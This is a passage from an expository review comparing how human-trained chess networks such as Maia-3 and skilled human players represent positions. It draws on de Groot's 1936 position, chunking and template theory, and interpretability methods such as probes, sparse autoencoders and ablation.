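# Do neural networks trained on human chess games represent positions the way skilled players do?

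## What it means to represent a position the same way

Psychologists have long used chess to study expert thinking. They trace much of a strong player's skill to chunks, familiar groups of pieces that the player stores in long-term memory and recognises as single units. More recently, computer scientists have used chess to study what goes on inside neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts on examples. Some chess networks are trained to win, while others, such as the Maia series, are trained to predict the moves that people of a given strength play, including their mistakes.

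A representation is the internal state, in a brain or a network, that carries information about a position and helps to determine the move. A network could predict a person's moves well and still represent the board quite differently, so accurate prediction does not establish that its representations are human-like. Whether they are has no clear answer without a definition of what counts as similar.

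### A position from 1936

In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the psychologist de Groot (1978) gave 19 players, from club amateurs to the world champion, the same middlegame position from one of his own games and asked each to think aloud while choosing a move.

The files of a chessboard run from a to h, left to right from White's side, and the ranks run from 1 to 8, starting at White's edge. In one position, it is White's move and material is equal. White has the king on g1, queen on d3, rooks on c1 and f1, bishops on a2 and g5, knights on c3 and e5, and pawns on a3, b2, d4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has the king on g8, queen on b6, rooks on c8 and f8, bishops on c6 and e7, knights on d5 and f6, and pawns on a7, b7, e6, f7, g6 and h7.

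Black has just moved the queen from d8 to b6, which was a mistake. The queen had been guarding the bishop on e7. Now only the knight on d5 guards it, and White can capture that knight. Black's other knight, on f6, is pinned, because moving it would expose the bishop on e7 to attack from White's bishop on g5. When the piece behind a pinned piece is the king, the pin is absolute, and the rules forbid the move because it would leave the king under attack, or in check.

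White's best move is to take the d5 knight with the a2 bishop. If Black recaptures with the bishop, White trades pieces on f6 and d5 and then moves a knight to d7, where it attacks the queen and a rook at once. This fork wins a rook for a knight. If Black recaptures with the knight, Black loses a piece. So Black has to recapture with a pawn, and even then de Groot found a forced win for White.

The players' reports give some idea of what a strong player notices. Alexander Alekhine, then world champion, first dimly recalled a similar tournament game, then named the probable opening, and only later listed candidate moves. Lodewijk Prins, a Dutch master, first noticed the weakness around Black's king, especially at f6, then the general picture, then the exchanges available in the centre. Four grandmasters (Alekhine, Keres, Fine and Euwe) chose the capture on d5, while a fifth, Flohr, preferred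 to take the bishop on c6. Many of the weaker players never mentioned the capture on d5. De Groot thought they had less trouble calculating deeply than considering the trade of a strong attacking bishop for a knight.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes how Maia-3, the newest of the Maia networks, would receive the same position, as a list of 352 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Twelve of them record which of the twelve kinds of piece, if any, stands on the square. For e5, the slot for a knight of the side to move holds a 1 and the other eleven hold zeros. The list also includes the same twelve numbers for each of the seven preceding positions, and two blocks of 128 numbers that encode the two players' ratings. The network scores every possible move and estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss, without searching through continuations. The input doesn't mark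 f6 as weak or e7 as loose, so the network has to compute such facts if they guide its choice of move.

De Groot's players did not see the earlier moves, and Keres complained that he did not know what the opponent had been planning.

The ratings are Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from results against other players. On the usual scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent of the points. Monroe and colleagues put the human range at roughly 500 to 3000. According to Litman's *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), an intermediate player in the United States federation might be rated 1200 and a local champion 2100, though online ratings run higher. In Maia-3 the rating works as a skill setting, so it can be changed to alter how the model plays without changing the weights.

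A neural network processes its input in successive stages of arithmetic called layers, and the numbers that a layer produces for a given position are its activations. The version of Maia-3 that Litman studied has eight layers with 16 attention heads in each. An attention head moves information between squares. For each square, it computes how much weight to give every other square, then adds in a weighted mixture of their contents. In an example from Monroe and colleagues, a head working from a white rook on c1 gives high weight to a pinned black knight on c5. One part of its calculation gives more weight to important pieces and another gives more weight to squares a rook's move away, and the knight scores well on both.

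### Three kinds of training

Chess networks differ most in what their makers train them to reproduce. For an imitation network such as Maia-3, the right answer is the move the person played. In the 1936 game, this was the capture on d5. If White had been a beginner who pushed a rook's pawn instead, that push would have been the right answer.

A self-play network learns without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies AlphaZero, which started from random weights and played against itself. Before each move, a search ran 800 simulations, and training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the result of the game. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of the same method.

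An engine-taught network learns to reproduce a chess engine's judgments. The recurring example in this literature is a transformer (a network built around attention heads) with 270 million weights, which Ruoss and colleagues trained on evaluations by the engine Stockfish. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines its activations. The training positions for such a network often come from human games, but the evaluations come from an engine. The boundaries between categories are not always clear. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network on stored self-play games of the engine Leela, so it learned from an engine without any human games.

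Self-play networks such as AlphaZero serve as a control. If AlphaZero's activations carry information about pins, imitation cannot be the reason. Finding the same information in Maia-3 would then be little evidence of the effect of human data, because information about pins is useful to anything that plays chess well. To attribute a similarity with human players to imitation, we would have to find it in networks trained on human games but not in self-play networks.

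### Reading activations and interfering with them

The most common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one chosen concept from a layer's activations. For a yes-or-no concept it computes

p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The z's are the activations, the w's and b are numbers that the probe learns in training, and p is the estimated probability that the concept applies. Suppose a toy layer has three activations, the concept is "White can fork two pieces", and the learned weights are 1.5, −1 and 0, with b = −1. A position with activations 2, 0.5 and 1 yields a sum of 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82. A position with activations 0.2, 1.2 and 3 yields −1.9, so p is about 0.13. The probe therefore classifies the first position as having a fork for White and the second as not having one. Researchers report the probe's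 accuracy on positions that were not used in training.

Real layers are much larger, with 16,384 activations each in AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues added a penalty that pushed most of the probe's weights to zero, so that the probe could not learn elaborate rules of its own. They also trained probes on the raw input and on random targets. The comparison with the input is essential because the piece placement already determines whether a fork exists, and no layer can add information about the board. But a layer can put that information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

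A good probe score is evidence that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the concept, and testing on held-out positions won't reveal this if the correlation holds there too. A bad score may mean that the information is absent, or that it is present in a form too spread out or too tangled for the probe to read. McGrath and colleagues make this point about threats, a concept that combines facts about the board with a judgment of how much they matter.

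Probes find only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit. Networks pack many features into the same activations, an arrangement called superposition, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes sparse methods as a way to pull them apart. The autoencoder turns the activations z into a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds z from f:

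f = ReLU(Ez + c), ẑ = Df + d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, ẑ is the rebuilt version of z, and training chooses E, D, c and d to keep ẑ close to z and the list f sparse. Each entry of f is a feature, which researchers name after training by looking at the positions that activate it most. A transcoder also uses a sparse list of features, but it predicts the output of one of the network's processing steps from that step's input, so its features describe part of the computation. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on Maia-3 and found features for forks and pins that were most active on the squares involved. They could make little sense of other features until they saw which square each activation belonged to.

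The names given to a network's features are still human guesses, based on the examples that activate each feature most strongly. How broad or narrow the features are also depends on the tool used to find them, because one broad feature tends to split into several narrow ones when the list of features is longer. This makes it harder to count a network's units and compare them with a player's.

Researchers have to intervene in a network to find out what it uses. In ablation, they remove one component's output and record how the network's choice changes. Litman does this to attention heads one at a time and measures the change in a single move's logit, the raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities. If a move's logit falls by one, its odds against any move whose logit doesn't change shrink by a factor of about 2.7. Ablation can show that a head matters to a move, but by itself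 it doesn't show what information the head supplied.

Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the network on two positions and copies some activations from one run into the other. For example, the two could be the 1936 position and an otherwise identical one with Black's queen still on d8, guarding the bishop. If activations copied from the original raise the score of the capture on d5 in the altered position, they carry something about the difference between the positions that affects the move. Both methods can put the network into a state that no real position produces, and its later computation may then be incoherent, a weakness that McGrath and colleagues point out for interventions in general.

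### Four senses of "the same"

The most modest claim is that a network and a skilled player have the same information. It gains support if probes can detect from Maia-3's layers that the e7 bishop is loose and f6 is weak, and do so better than from the raw input. But McGrath and colleagues took many of the concepts they probed for from the scoring function of the engine Stockfish 8, such as material, mobility and king safety. Chess manuals recommend similar checklists, yet *Intuition in chess* notes that highly skilled players very rarely evaluate a position that way. A successful probe may therefore be better evidence that the network represents what textbooks describe than that it represents what masters notice. The claim would be weakened if masters reliably noticed something that probes couldn't find in any layer, or if the network had information that masters lack. There are hints of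 the latter in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, where grandmasters who studied ideas drawn from the network called some of the moves "not natural".

Two people can hold the same information in different units, as when one remembers a phone number as ten digits and another as three familiar blocks. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) inferred players' units from the pauses they made while rebuilding a position from memory. The counterpart in a network would be a feature that responds to a group of pieces, such as a castled king and its pawns, responds much less when one of them is missing, and is unaffected by changes elsewhere on the board. Features tied to single pieces, squares or moves would be evidence that the network doesn't use the same units as players. Maia-3's designers built it around 64 separate squares, so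 if its features turn out to cover single squares, the cause may be the architecture rather than anything the network learned from people.

Representing a position the same way also means using the information in the same way to choose a move. Euwe and the American master Raymond Weinstein both chose the capture on d5, but Euwe pointed to the weak knight on f6 and Black's badly placed bishops, while Weinstein said the main reason was to get rid of a weakness in White's own position. Even when two masters choose the same move, then, we can't conclude that they chose it for the same reasons. For a network, the evidence has to come from ablation or patching. If the network uses the information that the bishop is loose, disturbing the activations that carry it should lower the score of the capture. If the score stays the same, the network represented the information but didn't use it. *Playing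 Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind in the earlier network Maia-2. It examined positions where Maia-2 finds the best move at a high skill setting but blunders at a low one, with a blunder defined as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points compared with the best move. Probes read chess concepts about equally well at both settings.

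The evidence about human players is weaker, because researchers can't remove a chunk from a player's memory to test its effect. They can change the position and see whether the player chooses a different move, or ask players to describe their thinking. De Groot warned that spoken reports leave out steps that pass too quickly or never reach awareness, so a step's absence from a report is weaker evidence than its presence.

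Finally, networks and players might change in the same way as skill grows. In *Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess*, experts' groupings of chess patterns formed four clusters, one for each tactic, and intermediate players' groupings were similar but looser. A network would match this if its units were larger or its groupings sharper in strong play than in weak play. If the weak and strong versions had the same units and information and differed only in the move chosen, that would be evidence against a match. The comparison depends on whether "weak" and "strong" refer to early and late stages of one network's training, separate networks trained on the games of weak and strong players, or one network with its skill setting turned down and up. Turning up the setting doesn't change the network's weights, so it is a poor model of years of practice, but it may still reproduce differences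 between the players in the training data.

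## Chunks and templates in the memory of skilled players

Years of practice change how much of a position a player can take in at a glance, and much of what psychologists believe about players' representations comes from tests of this ability. De Groot ran the best-known early test. He showed players a position from a master game they didn't know for 2 to 15 seconds, then removed it and asked them to rebuild it on another board. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that de Groot's grandmaster put 93 percent of the pieces on the right squares after 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest player, who was still about class A strength (a US rating of 1800 to 1999, where masters start at 2200), barely reached half. De Groot found no comparable gap in how many moves strong and weak players considered.

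### Recalling and copying positions

Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a class A player and a beginner. Their main positions came from games between advanced players, at about the 21st move, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. After five seconds the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces of real positions over the board at random. On these boards all three players placed only two or three pieces correctly, and the master did slightly worse than the beginner. The master's advantage therefore depended on arrangements of the kind that occur in games, rather than on a better memory in general.

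The master's sixteen pieces were well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's strongest players recalled. Chase and Simon attributed the shortfall to their positions, some of which came from the middle of an exchange. The master complained of being unable to get the "sense" of these. On nine calmer positions, the three players scored 81, 49 and 33 percent. The master recognised four of the nine within a second but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83 against 79 percent), so knowing the game apparently helped little.

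Chase and Simon tried to identify players' chunks with the copy task. The position stayed in view on the player's left while the player rebuilt it on an empty board in front, glancing back as often as necessary. Chase and Simon assumed that a player picks up one chunk per glance. Players rarely took more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance, but they averaged about three seconds between pieces when they glanced back in between. In the recall task, players had no position to glance at, so Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks.

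Turning one's head takes time, so the longer pauses are weak evidence by themselves. The order in which the players placed the pieces is better evidence. For each successive pair, Chase and Simon noted whether one piece attacked the other, defended it, stood on an adjacent square, or shared its colour or type. They then compared the results with those for all possible pairs on the boards, which show what to expect if the players had placed pieces in random order. The figures below are percentages of pairs from game positions, for all three players combined.

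| Relation between the two pieces | All pairs on the board | Copying, same glance | Copying, new glance | Recall, under 2 seconds | Recall, over 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 32.0 | 2.8 | 20.3 | 3.1 | 25.8 |
| Mostly pawns side by side | 1.1 | 16.4 | 1.4 | 21.6 | 1.3 |
| Mostly pawns in a diagonal chain | 1.6 | 23.0 | 0.9 | 17.9 | 2.6 |
| Adjacent pieces of different types, one defending the other | 4.7 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |

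Pairs within a glance look much like pairs separated by a short pause in recall, and both differ from chance. Pairs separated by a glance or a long pause are much closer to chance. The last row is an exception because players often placed neighbouring pieces one after the other even after a long pause. Chase and Simon thought players used the half-built board as a prompt for what to recall next, so the boundaries between chunks aren't entirely clear-cut.

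Across 14 positions the master produced 77 chunks of two or more pieces, and 60 of them were familiar formations, namely pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour. The three players linked pieces by much the same relations, so the players differed mainly in the size of their chunks. In middlegame positions the first chunk that the master recalled averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. The master also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 compared with 5.3 for the beginner. This surprised Chase and Simon, who had assumed that everyone's short-term memory holds about the same number of chunks.

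The study had only one master, who was not playing much at the time, and the chunks may have been small because a hand can hold only a few pieces. Gobet and Simon repeated it in *Expert Chess Memory* (1998) with 26 players, who placed pieces on a screen with a mouse. Masters recalled 92 percent of the pieces in game positions, experts 57 percent and class A players 32 percent. On random boards the figures were 19, 14 and 12 percent. After subtracting the time needed to move the mouse, about 80 percent of the intervals between pieces placed after the same glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with 1 percent when the player looked back at the position in between. Switching screens took about a second, which must account for part of that difference. The assumption of one chunk per glance fails for this group, since one master looked at each game position only once before copying it.

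Gobet and Simon also describe an experiment by Chi that identified groups without relying on pauses. Players drew lines around the groups they saw on a diagram. When they rebuilt positions, they took about 1.5 seconds to place another piece from the same group and about 3 seconds to place one from a different group.

But the two-second rule can also pick out "chunks" that players had not stored in memory. Gobet and Simon (1996) applied it to random boards in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*. The largest group averaged about four pieces at every skill level, and some groups had six or seven. A few may have been familiar patterns that arose by chance. Others were probably groups that the player made up on the spot, such as three white pawns on one diagonal.

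Comparing players with people who have no chess memory helps to separate stored chunks from improvised ones. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) tested 25 rated players and 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. Everyone saw and rebuilt each board five times. The researchers ignored pauses and counted pieces as a chunk if a person placed them together on both the first and second attempts, with no other piece in between. One participant placed the same six pieces together both times, although the two-second rule would have split them into three chunks. This method avoids the main weakness of the earlier ones. On game positions, players and non-players differed in almost every characteristic of their chunks, and among the players the size of the largest chunk increased with rating.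 The highest rating was 2166, so the study included no masters.

### How a chunk comes to mind

Chunking theory explains these results by proposing that skilled players store a stock of patterns in long-term memory and can find them quickly. Simon and Gilmartin turned part of the theory into a program called MAPP. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the program starts from a piece that stands out and tries to recognise the cluster around it. If it succeeds, it stores a symbol for the chunk in short-term memory and moves to another piece. It stops when nothing else stands out or it has seven chunks.

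A discrimination network recognises chunks through a branching series of tests on features of the board. The answer to each test determines which test comes next, and the path leads to a node that holds a chunk. Unlike a neural network, it has no numerical weights, and anyone can read its tests.

Gobet and Simon give the example of a chunk made up of White's castled king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3. Suppose that a player looks at that corner of the board and the network tests for these pieces one at a time, say the three pawns from f2 to h2, then the king, then the knight. The theory allows about 10 milliseconds per test, so if all five pieces are there, the network reaches the full chunk in about 50 milliseconds.

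The network then places a pointer to the chunk in short-term memory. The pointer takes up one of about seven places, even though the chunk contains five pieces. To rebuild the position, the player follows the pointer back to long-term memory and retrieves the pieces one after another, a few hundred milliseconds apart. Finding the next chunk takes longer, which produces the pause.

In the 1936 position from de Groot's experiment, White's king and three pawns are on the squares just listed, but there is no knight on f3, so the last test fails and the network returns a smaller chunk of four pieces. The rook on f1 and the knight on e5 have to be part of other chunks or take up places of their own. Black's king is on g8 behind pawns on f7, g6 and h7, so it fails the first test and goes down another branch. That branch also leads to a chunk if the player has often seen a king behind a pawn on g6,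 but otherwise it leads only to fragments.

Chase and Simon suggested that recognising a chunk and storing its label takes about two seconds. This is hard to reconcile with their own recall data, because a player would then store only two or three chunks in five seconds, and the master recalled more than seven. In later experiments that Gobet describes, masters correctly placed about 70 percent of the pieces after seeing a position for one second. Recognition must therefore be much faster than Chase and Simon thought, and the two seconds are more plausibly the time spent searching for the next chunk during recall.

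The network grows as the player meets new patterns. Gobet estimates that learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. *In search of templates* (Gobet and Jackson, 2001) studied the early stages of this process in two people who knew almost nothing about chess and were trained to memorise positions over fifteen sessions. Recall and chunk size both grew as power functions of the form R = aNᵇ, where N is the amount of practice. The sample was very small, but the study followed the same people as they learned, whereas most of the evidence compares strong players with weak ones, who may have differed in other ways before they took up the game.

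In the theory, a chunk also serves as the condition of a rule, so recognising a formation brings to mind a move or plan that has often gone with it. Recall experiments can't test this, because players don't choose moves in them. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) cites some support from a study by Saariluoma, in which players solving chess problems tended to choose a stereotyped checkmate even when an unfamiliar one took fewer moves.

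Players seldom mention chunks when they think aloud. According to Gobet and Simon, masters describe openings and plans but almost never clusters of pieces that defend or attack one another. Masters may find these clusters too obvious to mention, or they may have no words for many of them.

### Fifty thousand chunks, tied to their squares

Simon and Gilmartin's program recalled more than class A players did and less than masters. By extrapolating from its results, they estimated that 10,000 to 100,000 chunks would explain a grandmaster's recall. Later authors usually say that a master has about 50,000.

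A later simulation by Gobet and Simon shows why the range is so wide. Recall in their program rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, N:

recall = a + b log N

On such a curve, going from 1,000 chunks to 10,000 improves recall as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, so a small error in the target recall score causes a large error in the estimated number of chunks.

The number also fits poorly with the assumed speed of learning. Learning 50,000 chunks at eight seconds each would take about 111 hours, yet Simon and Chase thought that mastery takes at least ten years. Gobet explains the difference by saying that players also have to learn moves, plans and larger structures, and link all of these to the chunks.

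The psychologist Holding, the best-known critic of chunking theory, thought that as few as 2,500 chunks might account for the recall results. He suggested that a chunk records how its pieces stand in relation to one another but not which squares they occupy. One chunk could then cover four formations that require separate chunks under chunking theory: White's king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, Black's king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and the same two formations on the other side of the board.

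To test whether chunks record only the relations between pieces, Gobet and Simon showed 25 players positions of about 25 pieces for five seconds each. They left some positions unchanged and flipped others from top to bottom, which exchanges the two sides, so that White's castled king becomes Black's. They flipped others from left to right, which moves a king from g1 to b1, and flipped the rest both ways. Flipping a board preserves every attack, defence and adjacency, so players should recall all four kinds equally well if chunks record only relations.

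Gobet and Simon also tested a simplified version of CHREST, a program that Gobet had developed from MAPP, on similar positions. The program learned its chunks from several thousand positions in grandmaster games, and each chunk specified exact squares. The table gives the average percentage of pieces recalled. It combines the unchanged boards with those flipped from top to bottom, because that flip made little difference to either the players or the program.

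| | Unchanged, or flipped top to bottom | Flipped left to right, or both ways | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3 | 62.9 | 14.4 | 19% |
| Experts | 49.7 | 38.6 | 11.1 | 22% |
| Class A players | 34.5 | 27.5 | 7.0 | 20% |
| Simplified CHREST | 64.3 | 52.9 | 11.4 | 18% |

At each level players lost about a fifth of what they would otherwise have recalled, which counts against Holding's suggestion in its pure form. The four fifths they still recalled need not count in its favour, because CHREST, whose chunks were all tied to location, lost about as much as the players did. Many small patterns occur on both sides of the board, so chunks tied to squares are enough to recall much of a mirrored position.

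The program's overall scores are less informative than its losses because it counted a piece as recalled if any recognised chunk had that piece on the right square, with no penalty for pieces it got wrong.

A mirrored position also looks strange as a whole, which could explain the players' poorer recall without any appeal to chunks. Saariluoma's experiments help rule out that explanation. He assembled boards from the quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its original corner, and players recalled them about as well as real positions. When he swapped the quarters of a single position diagonally, recall fell almost to the level of random boards. Recall depended on whether the pieces were on their usual squares, even when the whole position came from no real game.

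None of this shows that everything a player knows is tied to squares. Gobet and Simon allow that players may also have more general patterns that take longer to apply, and that many chunks on different squares could bring to mind the same plan, such as an attack on the king.

Stronger players also recall random boards better than weaker players do, although Chase and Simon's results didn't show this. Textbooks long reported that masters lose their entire advantage on such boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, gathered thirteen experiments in which players saw random boards for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in twelve of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's own. If skill made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur fewer than two times in a thousand.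 The effect is small, about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five on game positions. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect it.

Strong players' slight advantage in recalling random boards did not come from guessing, since masters put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did in the experiments where Gobet and Simon could check. A large stock of chunks would explain the advantage, because the more patterns a player knows, the more often one of them appears on a random board by chance. CHREST showed the same slight improvement on random boards as it learned from real games. Another possible explanation is that masters know the board itself better. For example, they are quicker to see that a1 and c2 are a knight's move apart, and could use that to link two pieces in an unfamiliar arrangement.

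### Templates

By the 1990s psychologists had several results that the original theory couldn't explain. If a player holds a position only as pointers in short-term memory, spending half a minute on something else should make the player forget it. Gobet reports that Charness tried this and found that recall fell by only 6 to 8 percent. Even choosing a move in a different position reduced recall only slightly.

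In *Templates in chess memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), players up to grandmaster strength saw as many as five positions for five seconds each, then rebuilt them from memory. The percentage they recalled fell as the number of boards rose, but strong players still placed more pieces than chunking theory allowed. One master trained until he could rebuild nine positions with more than 70 percent accuracy, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly. If short-term memory has seven places, each would have to hold about 23 pieces on average. The master used a memory technique based on the names of famous players, so the nine-board result is better evidence of what training can achieve than of how masters ordinarily see a position. The results with up to five boards don't have this problem.

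Much larger chunks would fit the data, and in the replication with the mouse, masters' and grandmasters' largest chunks averaged as many as 17 pieces. But the more pieces a chunk specifies, the more rarely that exact arrangement occurs, so a player would need an immense number of large chunks to recognise anything often. Suppose an opening usually leaves a dozen pieces on the same squares, while a bishop may be on any of four squares, a rook on any of three, and a pawn on either of two. A player would need 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 complete chunks to cover all the combinations.

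A template represents a group of similar positions with one structure. Its core is a large chunk, typically of about a dozen pieces, and its slots hold what varies, such as the location of a bishop, rook or pawn. A slot can start with a default value, such as the bishop's most common square, which the player corrects after seeing the board. Slots can also hold chunks, plans and likely moves. Filling a slot takes less than a second, whereas learning the template may take hours. Gobet and Simon expected masters to have several thousand templates, experts to have them for positions they often play, and class A players to have few.

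CHREST forms templates from its discrimination network. Several branches below a large chunk might each test for a bishop on a different square, such as e3, f4 or g5. When enough branches test for the same type of piece, CHREST replaces the separate possibilities with a slot for that piece. When enough branches test the same square, it creates a slot that records what stands there. Slots therefore develop wherever the games a player has studied are alike in most respects and differ in one.

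Template theory fixes the original theory's failures fairly directly. Once a player has filled a template's slots with the details of a position, those details are in long-term memory, so half a minute of other work disrupts them less. A player needs only one template per board to remember five boards. The theory also fits how masters talk. Alekhine named the probable opening of the 1936 position before he considered any moves, as one would expect if he had recognised a type of position, although he could have identified the opening in some other way.

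CHREST matches human players well but unevenly. One version of the program reproduced players' eye movements in considerable detail, and Gobet reports that another fits the results with several boards. Other predictions did less well. Mirrored boards should contain fewer familiar cores, so the largest chunk should shrink, but it shrank only from about 7.6 pieces to 7.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Gong and colleagues note that CHREST also predicts that strong and weak players recall about the same number of chunks after a brief look. In the mirror-image study, masters recalled 3.8 and experts 4.1, but class A players only 2.3. Gobet thought that a template might stay active after it leaves short-term memory, which would help to explain why interruptions do so little harm, but the 1998 version of the program didn't include this. Researchers infer slots from how much players remember,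 so the evidence for slots is less direct than the evidence that players group pieces and tie the groups to squares.

### Rival accounts

Besides objecting to the number of chunks, Holding proposed his own theory, SEEK (search, evaluation, knowledge). According to this theory, masters play better because they search more and better, judge the resulting positions more accurately and know more general principles. They remember the gist of a position and don't need a vast stock of exact patterns. Holding and Reynolds showed partly randomised positions to players ranging from novices to experts. Stronger players recalled the positions no better than weaker ones but found better moves in them.

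Gobet and Simon reply that players keep recognising patterns while they look ahead. A position with no familiar patterns may lead after two moves to one that is full of them, and a memory test on the first position would miss this. Chase and Simon had already described the process this way in 1973, so the idea predates the experiment. The reply does make the theory harder to refute, since no test of the starting position could count against it. The experiment still shows that how well players recall a position does not always match how well they choose a move in it.

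Holding also argued that chunks made up mostly of pawns suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon answer that players can tell from pawn formations where the other pieces belong. They concede his points that the original chunks were too small and that players store information in long-term memory faster than chunking theory allowed, and they present templates as the remedy for both. They mainly object that Holding never specified his own theory closely enough to test. He did not explain, for instance, how a master finds the relevant general knowledge within seconds of seeing the board. Memory experiments can't settle the separate question of how much players rely on search.

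In Ericsson and Kintsch's theory of long-term working memory, experts learn systems of cues in advance, called retrieval structures, which let them store new information directly in long-term memory and find it again. The theory therefore does not limit expert memory to seven chunks. A familiar route serves as a retrieval structure when people memorise a long list by imagining each item at a place along it. For chess, Ericsson and Kintsch propose a mental board of 64 squares that also relates the pieces to one another.

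Gobet, who defends a competing theory, objects that storing each piece separately would be too slow. To store up to 32 pieces in five seconds, a player would have to store one about every 160 milliseconds, and the other experts Ericsson studied needed at least a second per item. If players store whole patterns on the mental board, the timing works, but then the account relies mostly on pattern recognition, as chunking theory does. The two accounts are closer than this exchange suggests, because Gobet and Simon took the idea of a retrieval structure from the same line of research when they designed templates. The difference still matters for a comparison with neural networks, because a memory that files each piece under its square would resemble the input of Maia-3 more closely than a memory made up of chunks would.

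Researchers also disagree about what holds a chunk together. In Chase and Simon's data, players placed an attacking piece and its target one after the other more often than chance only when the two stood on adjacent squares, which suggests that proximity matters more than attack. But Chase and Simon then looked for the strongest attacks in the master's 14 positions and found 18, mostly against the king. In 11 of them, at least two attackers were in the same chunk, usually without their target. Two pieces that attack the same king from different directions may have no direct relation, so counting relations between pairs will miss what connects them.

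Gong and colleagues describe a later experiment by Linhares and Brum in which stronger players were better at grouping positions by abstract relations, regardless of which squares the pieces were on. They also cite a study in which players saw and rebuilt each position twice, and the errors that separated strong players from weak ones were mainly missed attacks. The tactical clusters in *Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess* also fit the idea that skilled players represent abstract relations, because a tactic such as a fork depends on what the pieces do and can occur anywhere on the board.

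Bilalić and Gobet replied that the players in the first of these experiments used abstract relations because the instructions told them to. Linhares and Brum answered that only the experts could follow those instructions. Both points seem right. A grouping task shows which distinctions players can draw when asked, while a five-second recall test is closer to showing what they register unprompted. Lane and Gobet also found that players of different strengths form chunks from the same kinds of relation, which agrees with Chase and Simon's original data. Charness suggested that skilled players have several kinds of representation and use whichever suits the task. If so, a network could resemble players in recall but differ from them in how it groups positions by tactic, or the other way round.

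### A checklist for chunks and templates

The experiments on players suggest six properties to look for in another system, but some would be stronger evidence than others. A feature tied to particular squares would be weak evidence by itself because of Maia-3's square-by-square design. A feature that combines several pieces and depends on how often they appear together in human games would be much stronger evidence of something like a chunk.

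| Property | Evidence from players | What to look for in a network's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Several pieces in one unit | Players place related pieces in quick succession | It responds to the combination, and only weakly to the pieces separately |
| Tied to squares | Flipping a board from left to right costs about a fifth of recall | Its response falls when the same group moves elsewhere on the board |
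| Built by exposure | Novices' chunks grow with practice, and random boards remove most of a master's advantage | It favours groups that are common in the training games over equally useful rare ones |
| Recognised as a whole | Masters recall most of a position after one second | Its response drops sharply when one essential piece is missing |
| Linked to moves | Players choose a familiar checkmate over a shorter, unfamiliar one | Disturbing it changes the score of a move that usually goes with the pattern |
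| Fillable slots (templates only) | Players remember several boards at once, and interruptions do little harm | It keeps responding to the core when other pieces change, while related activations record which version is on the board |

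## How networks learn to imitate human moves

The designers of an imitation network choose how to encode a position, what kind of arithmetic the layers perform and how to score each prediction. Training on human games determines the rest. The designers do not build in chunks or templates, so the network would have to learn them from the games.

### One position through Maia-3

Take the 1936 position again, with White to move and both players rated 1500. To get the 128 numbers that encode each player's rating, Monroe and colleagues mix two learned lists, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000:

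e(k) = γ·e_weak + (1 − γ)·e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

For a rating of 1500, γ is 0.7, so the mixture is 70 percent weak and 30 percent strong. All 64 squares get the same rating numbers, so the skill setting can affect the computation from the first layer.

The largest version of Maia-3 turns the 352 input numbers for each square into 1,024, which eight layers then revise. After the last layer, the network computes two vectors for every square, q for the square as the start of a move and k for the square as its destination. The score for taking the d5 knight with the a2 bishop is

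s(a2→d5) = q(a2)·k(d5)/√d,

where d is the length of the vectors. This yields 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores, plus some extra ones for pawn promotions. The softmax function converts them to probabilities:

p(move) = exp(s(move)) / (sum of exp(s) over all moves).

Suppose the capture on d5 scores 2, Flohr's capture on c6 scores 1, a quiet rook move scores 0, and every other move scores too low to matter. The probabilities of the three moves are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

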